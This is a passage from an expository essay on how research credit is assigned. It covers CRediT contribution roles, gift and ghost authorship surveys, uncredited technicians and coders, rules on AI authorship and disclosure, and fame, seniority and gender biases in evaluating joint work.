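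Authors who specialize can't easily be accountable for the whole work. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, 2016) analysed 87,002 papers from the PLOS journals, which require authors to declare their contributions. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, 27–29% of authors had done only one of five main tasks. Across all fields, authors with a single task had most often run experiments. Someone who only ran the experiments can answer for them, but probably not for the statistics.

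In these papers, only 45.5% of authors claimed to have written any of the text. The rest may still have met the ICMJE rules, which accept critically reviewing a draft in place of writing it. The main PLOS categories had no separate entry for that kind of review.

### How common gift and ghost authorship are

Many researchers have seen teams ignore authorship criteria. In *Women’s and Men’s Authorship Experiences*, Banks, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,565 university researchers in 12 countries and found that 68% had seen gift authorship and 55% ghost authorship.

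These percentages measure how many people have ever seen the practice, so they are a poor guide to how many papers it affects. If 3% of papers had a gift author and a researcher had worked on 40 unrelated papers, the chance of having seen at least one case would be 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. If the rate were 18%, six papers would give the same chance.

Surveys that ask researchers about one specific paper give a better idea of the rate. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (2024) pooled 11 such surveys with 4,272 respondents. On average, 18% thought that at least one co-author of the paper had not done enough to meet the ICMJE criteria. Results varied widely between surveys, and nine of the 11 questioned only corresponding authors, who may have agreed to the honorary authorship. Two older studies of biomedical articles, cited by Larivière and colleagues, found gift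 authors on 18–19% of articles and ghost authors on 8–11%.

Retraction Watch's *Gift authorship common in psychology, survey suggests* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a Belgian survey of more than 800 psychology researchers. Almost half had seen gift authorship more than once, and far fewer had seen ghost authorship. But most of these surveys went to people who publish, so they may have missed people who were left off their only paper.

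Junior researchers report more gift and ghost authorship. Pruschak and Hopp (2022), in *And the credit goes to …*, asked social scientists about their most recent paper. PhD students reported 51% more cases of gift authorship and 127% more cases of ghost authorship than would be expected from their other characteristics. In *The person in power told me to*, a survey of 1,336 PhD students in five European countries, about three in ten had given authorship to a more powerful person who had not earned it.

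The 12-country survey is large but not representative. Banks and colleagues recruited collaborators through their own networks and management researchers' mailing lists, and about 60% of the sample came from North America. People with a grievance about authorship may also have been more willing to answer.

### Differences between women and men

Women in the same survey reported more disagreements than men about who should be an author and about author order. They also felt less comfortable discussing authorship and worried more about not receiving the credit they deserved. The differences were small, ranging from 0.21 to 0.29 standard deviations. The largest was in disagreements about who should be an author, which a randomly chosen woman would report more of than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time.

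The gap varied a lot between the 46 groups of respondents, so a single average may not describe any particular university. The questions were about experiences, so the answers don't show whether women received less credit for the same work. Pruschak and Hopp found no significant difference between women and men in ghost authorship on their latest paper.

Men and women may both suffer when teams discuss authorship too late. Only 12% of respondents said their teams always set out roles at the start of a project, and 53% said they discussed author order while writing the paper. Banks and colleagues recommend a written authorship agreement that the team revises as people's roles change. This is sensible because outside help with a dispute may not be available later. ICMJE leaves disputes to the authors' institutions, but a 2020 review that Banks and colleagues cite found that 76% of US research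 universities had no authorship policy or formal way to resolve disputes.

### The 14 CRediT roles

Journals began publishing contribution statements in the late 1990s, each with its own categories. Larivière and colleagues found 20,667 different labels in the PLOS papers they studied, many of which described the same task in slightly different words. *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021) describes how medical journals and standards organizations then worked together on a common list, CRediT.

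CRediT was developed in 2014, launched in 2015, and became an American national standard in January 2022. *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), published by the US standards organization NISO, lists the 14 roles alphabetically, but they are easier to follow when grouped by the kind of work.

| Kind of work | CRediT roles |
|---|---|
| Ideas and design | Conceptualization (ideas and overall aims); methodology (designing methods and models) |
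| Producing results | Investigation (running experiments or collecting data); software; formal analysis (statistics and similar techniques); data curation (cleaning, labelling and maintaining data); validation (checking that results can be reproduced) |
| Money and materials | Funding acquisition; resources (such as samples, patients, instruments and computing) |
| Management | Supervision (oversight and mentoring); project administration |
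| Presentation | Visualization (figures and other displays); writing – original draft; writing – review and editing |

Having a CRediT role, such as funding acquisition, does not by itself make someone an author.

About 850,000 papers published in 2024 used CRediT, according to a count cited in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*. That was 22.5% of the 2024 papers whose full text was available in one large database.

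### How to read a statement

Conceptualization, supervision and writing the original draft are the clearest signs of leadership, although a supervisor may have given only general oversight. Methodology can also indicate leadership when the method is the paper's main contribution. A role is more informative when only a few authors have it.

The contribution statement in the survey by Banks and colleagues credits all 52 authors with reviewing and editing and 51 with investigation, so these roles barely distinguish one person from another. Only Banks is credited with writing the original draft, and only seven people with conceptualization. The statement also identifies people by initials, so a reader has to guess whether the "ST" who did the formal analysis is Scott Tonidandel or Srinivasan Tatachari.

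In journals that follow the ICMJE criteria, nearly every author should be credited with reviewing and editing, because anyone who did not draft the paper has to review it to qualify for authorship. The role therefore adds little to a candidate's case. If several authors have neither writing role, however, the paper may include gift authors or the contribution statement may be careless.

The roles also tend to reflect career stage. The PLOS papers used five older categories, which are close enough to CRediT to be useful.

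| Task | Share of authors credited | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Contributed materials or tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |

A committee that values only conceptual roles will tend to favour older candidates. Nearly half of all authors claimed to have conceived and designed the experiments, so this credit alone is weak evidence that someone had the main idea.

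### What a statement leaves out

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena publish a climate simulation. Priya spent 14 months writing the program and analysing its output. Tom spent two weeks fixing the code that draws the graphs and running one regression. Both also commented on the draft. Their entries are identical and accurate:

- **Priya:** software, formal analysis, writing – review and editing
- **Tom:** software, formal analysis, writing – review and editing

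Lena had the idea that made the simulation worth running, and she wrote the paper. A committee that counts roles would still rank her below Tom, because she has only two, conceptualization and writing – original draft.

The statement also can't show how difficult each task was or who else could have done it. If any graduate student could have run Tom's regression, his counterfactual contribution was close to zero. Lena's could be very large, or small if another group was about to publish the same idea. A reader also wouldn't learn that Priya had objected to Tom's entry, because the statement gives only the version the team submitted.

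Some formats record how much each author contributed. One used at the University of Calgary labels each contribution "lead" or "supporting", which would separate Priya from Tom but could not distinguish a 60–40 split from a 95–5 one. Ivaniš, Hren and colleagues (2011), in *Less Work, Less Respect*, asked 1,181 authors of papers submitted to a medical journal to rate their contribution to each of 11 tasks from 0 to 4. This scale provides more information, but authors have an incentive to rate themselves generously.

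### Whether statements are accurate

Contribution statements broadly match author order. In every field that Larivière and colleagues studied, first authors did more than 82% of the five tasks on average, last authors 60–68%, and middle authors 42–59%. Most of the papers were biomedical, where one would expect this pattern.

This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The same team writes the byline and the statement, so whoever puts a student fourth can also list only one role for that student. A field's customs may also affect both. About a quarter of authors in physics claimed all five tasks, compared with 10% or less in biomedical research and clinical medicine. Larivière and colleagues think the physics figure partly reflects a tradition of sharing credit equally, since large physics collaborations divide up their work.

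Evidence from outside a contribution statement is more useful. The LaTeX macros described in the previous section mostly match what authors reported about writing, but they can be used to check only that role.

A direct test would be to ask every author separately who did what, then compare their answers with each other and with the published statement. *Considering Contribution Statements* includes something close to this for one paper. It asked 21 researchers to assign roles for a recent paper, and one respondent chose a paper that one of the investigators had also worked on. The respondent's account contained gaps, mistaken memories and misused CRediT roles. One informal case doesn't show how common such errors are, and people might take more care over a statement they intend to publish.

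For an important hiring decision, a committee can run a small version of this test by asking the candidate and a co-author, separately, to describe the candidate's work on one paper. If the two disagree about who had the idea, the published statement is unlikely to settle who did.

### The debate in visualization research

*Considering Contribution Statements* (2026) is about contribution statements in visualization and human-computer interaction, where they are still uncommon. Several of its 21 participants thought CRediT suited other sciences better. The visualization role, for instance, refers to preparing a paper's figures, which is confusing when the paper presents a new kind of visualization. CRediT also has no clear place for designing an interface, recruiting participants or supplying expert knowledge of the subject. Some participants wanted finer categories, while others found the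 list too detailed.

Early-career participants were the most enthusiastic about contribution statements. One had written down their contributions to argue for first authorship. Another pointed out that the adviser still has the final say, so a student who disagrees with the adviser about the paper may have the same disagreement about the statement. Students may also credit a supervisor with extra roles to keep the relationship friendly. Others saw the statements as one more chore, and some senior researchers outside the field said they had never paid attention to them.

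The paper recommends that conferences and journals encourage but not require contribution statements, exclude them from page limits and allow flexible formats. Flexibility makes sense given how poorly CRediT fits some of this work. The case for keeping statements voluntary is weaker. If junior authors benefit most from statements and senior authors decide whether to include them, junior authors will often go without them under a voluntary system. But if statements were required, authors might fill them in without much thought. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short statement from any team of three or more and let the authors choose its format.

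The participants came mainly from one author's network of recent collaborators, so the study identifies the arguments but can't show how many people in the field accept each one. For now, a committee should not hold a missing contribution statement against a candidate from this field.

### AI systems as authors

ICMJE says that authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, however much of the text it wrote. The European Association of Science Editors gives the same advice in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024).

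Authors still have to disclose their use of AI. In January 2026, ICMJE added a separate section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, in which it asks authors to name the tool and explain what they used it for. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and use in collecting data, analysing it or making figures in the methods section. They should also describe their use of AI in the cover letter.

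ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* considers it generally acceptable to use AI to check spelling and grammar, but asks editors to judge AI-generated content in context. It also warns that authors may not admit to using AI when asked. EASE recommends that journals monitor compliance and regularly publish reports on it, though undisclosed use is likely to be hard to detect.

These rules make contribution statements harder to interpret. If Priya had used a coding assistant to write most of the simulation, the work might have taken her three months instead of 14, but she would still receive the software role, because CRediT has no entry for a tool. A committee that wants to know what she can do should read the AI disclosure alongside the statement, then ask her which parts of the program she designed and how she checked the rest.

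## Finding technical work that the author list hides

Contribution statements usually cover only the people in the byline, so someone who kept the microscope running or wrote the analysis program may appear in neither. Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, describes the same problem among the paid assistants who ran experiments for Robert Boyle in seventeenth-century England. Boyle published the results under his own name and seldom named the assistants. People gave credit only for knowledge, which they attributed to Boyle, and they saw the assistants' work as manual skill.

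### The formula behind the Krogh cylinder

In 1918 the Danish physiologist August Krogh looked at a slice of horse muscle under a microscope and saw that the capillaries formed a regular grid. He reasoned that each capillary must supply oxygen to a cylinder of tissue around it, and that any tissue too far away would die. To calculate that distance, he needed a mathematical model of oxygen flowing along the capillary and leaking outward. A man he called "the mathematician Mr. K. Erlang" supplied the formula. Krogh published the paper alone in 1919 and mentioned Erlang only in the text.

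The model became known as the Krogh cylinder. In *Who Created the Krogh Cylinder?*, Morris reports owning at least nine textbooks that cover it, only one of which mentions Erlang, in a footnote. Morris adds that nothing else is known about him. He was probably Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician now famous for his work on telephone traffic. If so, the missing name misled even Morris, who was trying to restore the credit.

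Erlang's share of the credit is debatable. Krogh saw the pattern and asked the question, and another mathematician could probably have solved the equation, so Erlang may have made little difference to the result. But Erlang had to choose the model's geometry and decide which processes to leave out, and a detailed derivation takes six or seven pages in a modern textbook. Many journals would now count this work as a substantial contribution.

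The custom continued into the 1980s. In 1983 a team at McMaster University published the first image of dopamine synthesis in the human brain without listing Raman Chirakal as an author. Chirakal, a young chemist without a PhD, had worked out how to make the short-lived radioactive tracer quickly and purely enough to inject into a person. Some people also leave themselves off the author list. Morris turned down co-authorship in the 1980s after helping a fellow student with her modelling, and later regretted it.

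### Why technical work disappears

Authorship depends heavily on writing, and formal criteria such as ICMJE's exclude technical staff who never work on the text. The University of Oxford's *If life science research needs fieldwork, it also needs equitable credit* describes how teams often also leave people who collect data in the field off the author list, because only tasks such as writing and analysis count as "real research".

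Technical staff also tend to work on many papers at once. In *Making the invisible visible*, Thompson, Bischof and colleagues (2026) studied the scientists who run shared imaging facilities, which support a growing share of life sciences research. If one of these scientists spends a week on each of 45 papers, that is about a year of work, but each team may think a week is too little for authorship. A student who spends a year on one paper will probably be its first author.

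Technical workers left off the author list may be named in the acknowledgements, but this is unreliable. Salandra, Miraldo and Criscuolo, in *Attribution of credit in acknowledgements*, point out that acknowledgements are voluntary and follow mostly unwritten rules. Authors may thank a technician alongside a funder and a spouse, or thank nobody. Scholarly databases rarely index these names. Even *Dataset of identified scholars mentioned in acknowledgement statements* leaves out non-scholars because they do not appear in bibliographic data and are hard to identify.

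Chemistry World's *Lab technicians are not always given the recognition they deserve* describes technicians at the top of their pay scale who struggle to build a CV that would get them promoted because they have no publications. British universities and research institutes that sign the Technician Commitment, launched in 2017, pledge to address this, including by deciding when technicians should be co-authors.

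### Matching authors to code

Software leaves a better record than most technical work. Programmers usually keep code in a repository, which logs each saved change (a commit) and the account that made it. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked 138,596 articles to their GitHub repositories. About 94% came from Papers with Code, a site that paired machine-learning papers with their code, so the results are more relevant to AI research than to laboratory science.

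Account names often differ from the names in a byline. Jane Doe might program as "jdoe" or under a nickname. Brown and colleagues therefore trained a language model to match authors to accounts, using most of 2,999 pairs that two people had labelled as matches or non-matches. In a check on 60 articles from other sources, 92% of the model's matches were correct, and it found 87% of the true matches.

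The main analysis covers 19,900 papers with three to 11 authors. The average paper had 4.8 authors, only one of whom had contributed code. For 28.6% of the papers, at least one person who had changed the paper's code repository did not match any author.

The abstract describes all these people as non-authors, which is too strong. Brown and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that 39% were non-authors, 30.5% were authors the model had missed, and 30.5% had profiles with too little information to tell. If each flagged paper had one unmatched contributor, between 11% and 20% of all papers would have a coder who was not an author. This range is rough because some papers have several unmatched contributors. The lower end seems more likely, because about half of the unclear group owned the repository and the typical member had made every commit in it, as one would expect of an author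 with an uninformative profile.

Many of the 78 confirmed non-authors did too little to be listed as authors. Of these, 59 had changed code, and their median share of the commits was about 3%. A quarter of those 59 made more than 10%, and leaving them out could be a serious omission.

The model missed authors more often when their names were not English, especially if they used a different, English name on GitHub, which exaggerates the number of hidden coders. The count can also be too low, because if three people write a program and only one uploads it, the other two are not recorded.

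### Who codes, and how often others cite them

Coding is mostly the first author's job. Brown and colleagues found that 69.8% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. But middle authors make up about a quarter of the authors who code, because there are many more of them than first authors. A committee hiring a research engineer should not assume that the third of six authors wrote none of the code.

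Corresponding authors contributed code more often than other authors (29.7% against 20.6%). Brown and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups, but they tested each group against 50% instead of against the other group. With more than 12,000 corresponding authors, a gap of nine percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Many corresponding authors may also be first authors, which could explain the gap.

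Each additional author who coded was associated with 4.2% more citations, after controlling for team size and the paper's age. The association was close to zero for preprints and about 6% for research articles. Having more authors who code may help a paper, or ambitious projects may attract both these authors and citations.

The results for individuals look much worse for people who code. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each. Among 53,681 researchers with at least three papers in the data, those who coded on some papers, but fewer than half, had an h-index 27% lower than those who never coded, after controlling for the number of publications, and those who coded on every paper had one 62% lower.

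The h-index comparison between coders and non-coders does not control for career age, which could explain much of the gap. An h-index can only rise over time, and the people who write the code are often students whose papers are still new. Among researchers who were most often first authors, the gap for those who always coded shrank to about a fifth, and those who coded occasionally had a higher h-index than those who never did. To find out whether coding itself holds people back, someone would have to follow coders and non-coders who started their careers in the same year. For now, a committee should not read an engineer's low h-index as a sign of weak work.

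### Making acknowledgements searchable

*Improving Acknowledgments Sections To Better Credit Research Contributors*, a preprint by Alex Holcombe and colleagues, proposes three changes to help databases find contributors who are not authors.

The first is for authors to include the ORCID, a permanent researcher ID number, of each person they thank, if that person agrees. A later version of the abstract adds CRediT roles. But this depends on authors thanking the right people. Technicians who don't publish also have little reason to register for an ORCID.

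The second is for publishers to ask for these names when authors submit a paper, as they already do for co-authors. This might remind authors of someone they had forgotten, but it would also give them another form to fill in, and some might shorten their acknowledgements to finish it faster.

The third step is for publishers to put the names, ID numbers and roles in the machine-readable file that accompanies an article. This step matters most, because databases are unlikely to pick up the names otherwise, but it is the only one authors cannot take alone. Contributorship Collaboration's *Tenzing update*, from the same group, describes a free tool that now produces the necessary data, but says the group knows of no publisher that uses it. Publishers have little incentive to supply the data while databases do not index it, which databases cannot do until they receive it. A large funder could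 resolve this by requiring the data for the papers it pays for.

Committees could still ignore a perfect index. A writer in The Transmitter notes that new credit systems have so far failed to replace the habit of looking at the first and last authors. *"Technical" Contributors and Authorship Distribution in Health Science* adds that detailed lists of contributions may make it seem acceptable to undervalue technical roles. A team could name a programmer in a well-formatted acknowledgement and feel that it had given her enough credit, when she should have been an author.

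Holcombe and colleagues describe two other routes. One is to relax the criteria for authorship, which would include more technicians but make the byline even less informative about who did what. The other is to publish datasets and protocols separately, each with its own contributors. This works only if people cite these outputs, and Brown and colleagues note that papers rarely mention or cite software.

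### When the builders sign every paper

Experimental particle physics solves the problem by counting technical work towards authorship. The large detector collaborations list every qualified member on each paper, and people can qualify by building, calibrating or running the detector.

The rule keeps builders from being forgotten, but it changes what authorship means. An author in a small biology team has usually done something for that particular paper, while an author in a detector collaboration may only have been a qualified member when the paper came out. Suppose an engineer helps build one component and the collaboration publishes 80 papers a year. After five years, her list of 400 papers could be identical to that of a physicist who led six of the analyses.

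Accountability also changes, because thousands of people cannot each check every calculation and readers have to trust the collaboration's internal review. UKSG's *Why it's important to know who did what in a research paper* treats the Higgs papers as a legitimate use of very long author lists, and this seems right. But outsiders who want to know what one person did need internal notes or a letter from a colleague.

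The rule would be hard to copy elsewhere. A detector collaboration has a membership list and controls its own data, while anyone can download an open-source program. Its developers may not know which papers used it, let alone be able to approve the text.

### TransformerLens

A good example from alignment research is TransformerLens, a free software library for studying what happens inside language models. Neel Nanda created it in 2022. Researchers use it to record a model's internal activity as it processes text, change part of that activity and see how the output changes. Without it, each team would have to write and debug much of the code for this itself.

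*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), for instance, presented a method for finding the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour. Its code relied on the TransformerLens library, but neither Nanda nor Joseph Bloom, the two people named in the library's suggested citation, was among the paper's five authors. The byline was fair, because the five did the research and the library is there for others to use. But a database of bylines would not link the paper to the people who built its main tool.

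Citing the library credits only some of the people who have worked on it. Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance, and many others have contributed code, but the suggested citation still names only Nanda and Bloom. A maintainer who spends a year keeping the library compatible with new models may gain no citations from that work.

It is useful for a funder to know how much the maintainer's work adds beyond what researchers would have had without it. If the library saves two weeks on each of 100 papers, it saves about four years of work. The saving would be smaller if researchers could easily switch to another library. Counting the maintainer's authorships would not help the funder estimate this saving.

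### How to search for hidden contributors

A committee can begin with the public records and use what it finds to decide what to ask the team.

| Where to look | What to look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements | Thanks for a specific task, such as "built the detector" or "cleaned the data" | Authors may omit people or thank them vaguely |
| Commit history | Who wrote the central parts of the code, and over what period | One person may have uploaded other people's work |
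| Papers on datasets and tools | Authors of resources that the focal paper used | The list may leave out later maintainers |
| Release notes | Who fixed faults or added features after publication | Many projects don't name individuals |
| The team | Work that left no written record | People forget, and may have reasons to exaggerate |

Commit counts are especially easy to misread, because one programmer may save every small correction separately while another saves a month of work in a single commit. Line counts are no better, because a program can generate thousands of lines automatically, and an AI assistant may have written much of the rest. Reading a few important changes and the discussion around them is more useful.

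In at least a tenth of the repositories that Brown and colleagues studied, the last commit came no later than the day the repository was created on GitHub. A history that short probably shows who published the code but very little about who wrote it.

A committee judging an engineer can start with the tools the engineer maintains and look for papers that used them. It can then ask the lead author of one or two of those papers what the engineer did, how long the project would have stalled without the engineer, and who else could have done the job. The committee should also ask whether anyone missing from the byline did work the paper depended on, because that may be the only way to find someone who repaired the instrument but never touched the code.

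## Correcting for fame, seniority and gender

Readers who can't tell who did what on a joint paper often assign credit based on what they know or assume about its authors. If one author is famous, they tend to give that person most of the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Assumptions about seniority and gender can affect credit in the same way.

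### What the Nobel laureates reported

Merton relied mainly on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that eminent scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little for similar work. This happened mostly when people of unequal reputation wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. One laureate in medicine explained how it could keep a young scientist from getting a job. If all of an applicant's papers also carry a famous name, the employer wonders how much of the work was the applicant's own.

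Some laureates tried to prevent this by leaving their names off joint papers, but those papers might then go unread. At the time, a typical chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a familiar name helped a paper get noticed. Other laureates put their junior colleagues first in the byline. Merton doubted that this helped much, and one laureate who listed himself last expected to get the credit anyway.

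The loss can be temporary. Merton reports that when junior authors later did good work independently, people gave them more credit for the earlier joint papers. But this added credit comes too late for a first job application, and it doesn't help people who have already left research.

Merton trusted the laureates because they were admitting to an unfair advantage. But they could not know how much of their credit was undeserved, since nobody had compared how the same work was received under different names.

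An assumption about who deserves credit can be right on average and still be wrong about particular papers. Suppose professors had the main idea for 80 of 100 papers they wrote with students. A committee that always credits the professor will be right 80 times, but 20 students will lose credit for their own ideas. Correcting the committee's general view of professors would not help those students, because the committee would still need to know who had the idea for each paper.

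### Three tests of fame

Famous scientists might get more citations simply because their papers are better. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (*Matthew*, 2012; published 2014) avoided this problem by studying papers already in print when an author became an investigator at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious US funder of biomedical research. The appointment could not change the content of those papers. The researchers matched more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators with the same number by scientists who were not appointed.

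The investigators' papers received 12% more citations than expected, or 56 instead of 50, according to The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*. The increase was larger for papers in new research areas or lower-profile journals. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the increase was short-lived, and larger for investigators with relatively low status before their appointment.

The institute may have chosen people whose work was about to become influential, which would produce some increase even without bias, but better work should have kept its lead for longer. The study measures attention to the whole paper, so it does not show how readers divided credit among the coauthors.

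Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers propose and agree on the technical rules of the internet. Announcements of new proposals sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al.", which hid some well-known authors and some unknown ones. If names affect how proposals fare, hiding them should narrow the gap between the two groups.

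Simcoe and Waguespack found that seeing authors' names accounts for up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between proposals by well-known and unknown authors. In a hypothetical case at the upper end of that range, 25% of proposals by well-known authors and 13% of those by unknown authors are published when readers can see the names, and hiding the names reduces the gap from 12 points to 3. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny.

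In an earlier version of their paper, Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming found little evidence that engineers simply preferred high-status authors. Instead, the engineers seemed to use names to decide which proposals deserved their attention. Proposals by well-known authors were also discussed more online, which may have helped improve them. Fame can therefore be partly responsible for a real difference in quality.

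Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice*. They submitted a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, his former PhD student, to a journal. Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Potential reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or no name, and 821 agreed to review the paper.

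| Name that reviewers saw | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Chance that neither of two reviewers recommends rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 27% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 12% |

If the two reviewers judge independently, as the last column assumes, the laureate's paper is about five times as likely as the novice's to receive no recommendation to reject. Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by 25 percentage points, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17.

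Because every reviewer judged the same manuscript, differences in quality cannot explain the result. But the experiment used only one paper and two names, and reviewers may have inferred more than fame from those names. Repeating it with several papers and pairs of authors would show how far the results generalize. No reviewer saw Smith and Inoua listed together, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would have divided the credit between them.

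### Senior coauthors

Economists expect less credit for a paper when they write it with someone senior. Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, surveyed 389 economists at leading US departments as part of a study of tenure. They asked respondents to suppose that a solo paper in the *American Economic Review* raised the chance of tenure by 15%, then to estimate how much other papers would raise it. Respondents estimated about 13% for a paper in the same journal with a junior colleague and about 9% for one with a senior colleague. Men and women gave similar answers.

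The tenure records neither confirm nor rule out this penalty. Men whose coauthors were all full professors were an estimated 4.4 percentage points less likely to get tenure than comparable men who had none, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 18 points lower to 9 points higher.

Some discount to a junior author's credit may also be fair. A supervisor who chose the question and designed the study deserves more credit than one who only funded it, but the byline usually looks the same in both cases. A committee should therefore find out what the senior author did before reducing the junior author's credit.

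### Women's joint papers and tenure

The main part of the study by Sarsons and colleagues covers 613 economists who came up for tenure at the top 35 US economics departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73% of the men and 52% of the women received tenure, although both groups had published similar numbers of papers. The table shows the increase in the chance of tenure associated with one more paper of each kind, after controls that included journal quality, citations, field and department.

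| One more paper | Men (percentage points) | Women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Written jointly, any coauthors | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Only male coauthors | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Only female coauthors | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Male and female coauthors | 8.2 | 11.3 |

Women who wrote all their papers alone got tenure about as often as comparable men. Among people who wrote every paper jointly, about 37% of women and 72% of men got tenure. If committees had treated women's papers like men's, the overall tenure gap of 22 percentage points would have shrunk by an estimated 8.5 points.

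One explanation is that committees assumed the men had done most of the work. Another is that the women did contribute less to papers they wrote with men. Sarsons and colleagues looked for signs that weaker women chose to work with stronger men, or that women turned to male coauthors after a slow start, and found little evidence of either. They also compared the later work of men and women who had been denied tenure, but the results were too noisy to show which explanation was right.

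Two results suggest that committees didn't simply move credit from women to men. Men gained almost as much from a joint paper as from a solo one, even when all their coauthors were men, so committees seem to have given the coauthors combined more than one paper's worth of credit. Women also showed no penalty on papers with both male and female coauthors, though the sample included only 137 women and this estimate is imprecise.

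The penalty was concentrated in less prestigious journals. A joint paper in one of the top five economics journals helped women about as much as men (7.9 and 8.3 points). A joint paper elsewhere added 2.9 points for men and nothing for women. As with the Howard Hughes appointments, assumptions about the author seem to matter more when readers are less sure of the work, although few women had papers in the top journals.

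The study uses more data to repeat a result from Sarsons's *Recognition for Group Work* (2017). This makes the pattern more reliable, but it is not an independent replication.

Sarsons and colleagues also studied sociologists, who list authors by contribution, and found no penalty for women's joint papers. Being first author was associated with a 5% higher chance of tenure for both sexes. The difference from economics may come from author order, since economists usually list authors alphabetically, but sociology also has more women, which could explain it instead.

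### Dividing credit when contributions are known

Tenure records can't show what each coauthor did, so Sarsons and colleagues ran two experiments in which they knew what each person had done. In the first, people took quizzes alone, and 506 others predicted how one man and one woman would score on a second quiz. Some predictors saw both people's first scores, while others saw only the sum of the two. The predictors knew that the two had worked separately, so they had no reason to think that one had relied on the other.

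Predictors who saw individual maths scores treated men and women alike, but those who saw only the total expected the woman to score 0.24 points lower out of five.

The researchers see this as evidence of bias in assigning credit, but the gap that predictors expected was close to the real one. Women averaged 2.51 on the maths quizzes and men 2.72, a difference of 0.21. The predictors' assumption was still unfair to any woman who had outscored the man she was paired with.

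Women scored 0.24 points higher on the grammar quiz, but predictors who saw only the total expected no significant difference. When the researchers told them the average scores of men and women, they overcorrected and predicted that women would score 0.84 points higher. The same information did not reduce the gap they expected in maths. Telling evaluators about group averages is therefore an unreliable way to correct their judgments.

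The second experiment asked 479 recruiters to choose candidates from short résumés for tasks on which men and women usually perform about equally. Gender made no difference when recruiters saw individual scores. When they saw only a pair's total score, women recruiters favoured women on both tasks, while men favoured men on a vocabulary task but showed no significant preference on a number task. These preferences roughly cancelled out, so there was no significant bias overall. Recruiters' beliefs about which sex was better at each task explained most of the difference between men and women recruiters.

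A short quiz is very different from years of research, but the experiments rule out unequal effort as an explanation, and in both, gender stopped mattering once evaluators could see what each person had done.

### Women missing from the byline

Women can also lose credit before anyone reads a paper, by being left off its author list. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) compared university records of who worked on research teams with the names on the resulting papers and patents. The data covered 128,859 people in 9,778 teams, according to Cosmos' *Women scientists are less likely to be credited for their work*. Women made up 48% of the workforce but less than 35% of the authors.

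Those two percentages imply that a woman was about 42% less likely than a man to be an author. Much of that gap reflects differences between women's and men's jobs. Northeastern University's *Women are credited less than men for their work in the sciences* reports that, among people with similar roles, experience and time on the project, women were 13% less likely to be named on a paper and 58% less likely to be named on a patent. If a man in a given position had a 10% chance of being named on a patent, a woman in the same position would have about a 4% chance.

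These controls could make the bias look too large or too small. Employment records show how long someone worked on a project but not who had the key idea, so they may miss real differences in contribution. But if a woman has a junior title because earlier employers undervalued her work, controlling for her title hides part of the bias.

Ross and colleagues conclude that unacknowledged work explains at least part of the gap between men's and women's output. According to a summary by AWIS, a US association for women in science, 43% of women and 38% of men in the study's survey had been left off a paper. The rules for authorship were often unclear, and the senior investigator usually decided who was credited. Pruschak and Hopp found no such difference between men and women in their survey, but they reached only published authors, while Ross and colleagues also had records of people who never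 became authors.

### Who takes the blame after a retraction

In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019) measured how citations to coauthors' earlier papers changed after a retraction. Eminent coauthors lost few citations, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent.

Readers could reach this result by reasoning from reputation. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that a well-known professor is careless and a 10% chance that an unknown student is. If they then learn that exactly one of the two was careless, the chance that it was the student is

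(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 84%.

If the coauthor had been another unknown student, the chance that the student made the mistake would have been 50%. The student looks much more guilty with a professor as coauthor, although nobody has learned anything about who made the mistake.

Sometimes the readers will be right, because junior researchers often do the experiments and handle the data. But a drop in citations can't show who was at fault. A committee considering someone with a retracted paper should read the retraction notice and any investigation report before drawing a conclusion. It should also ask the senior author what checks were in place, since a person who accepts credit for leading a study is responsible for supervising it.

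### What an evaluator can do

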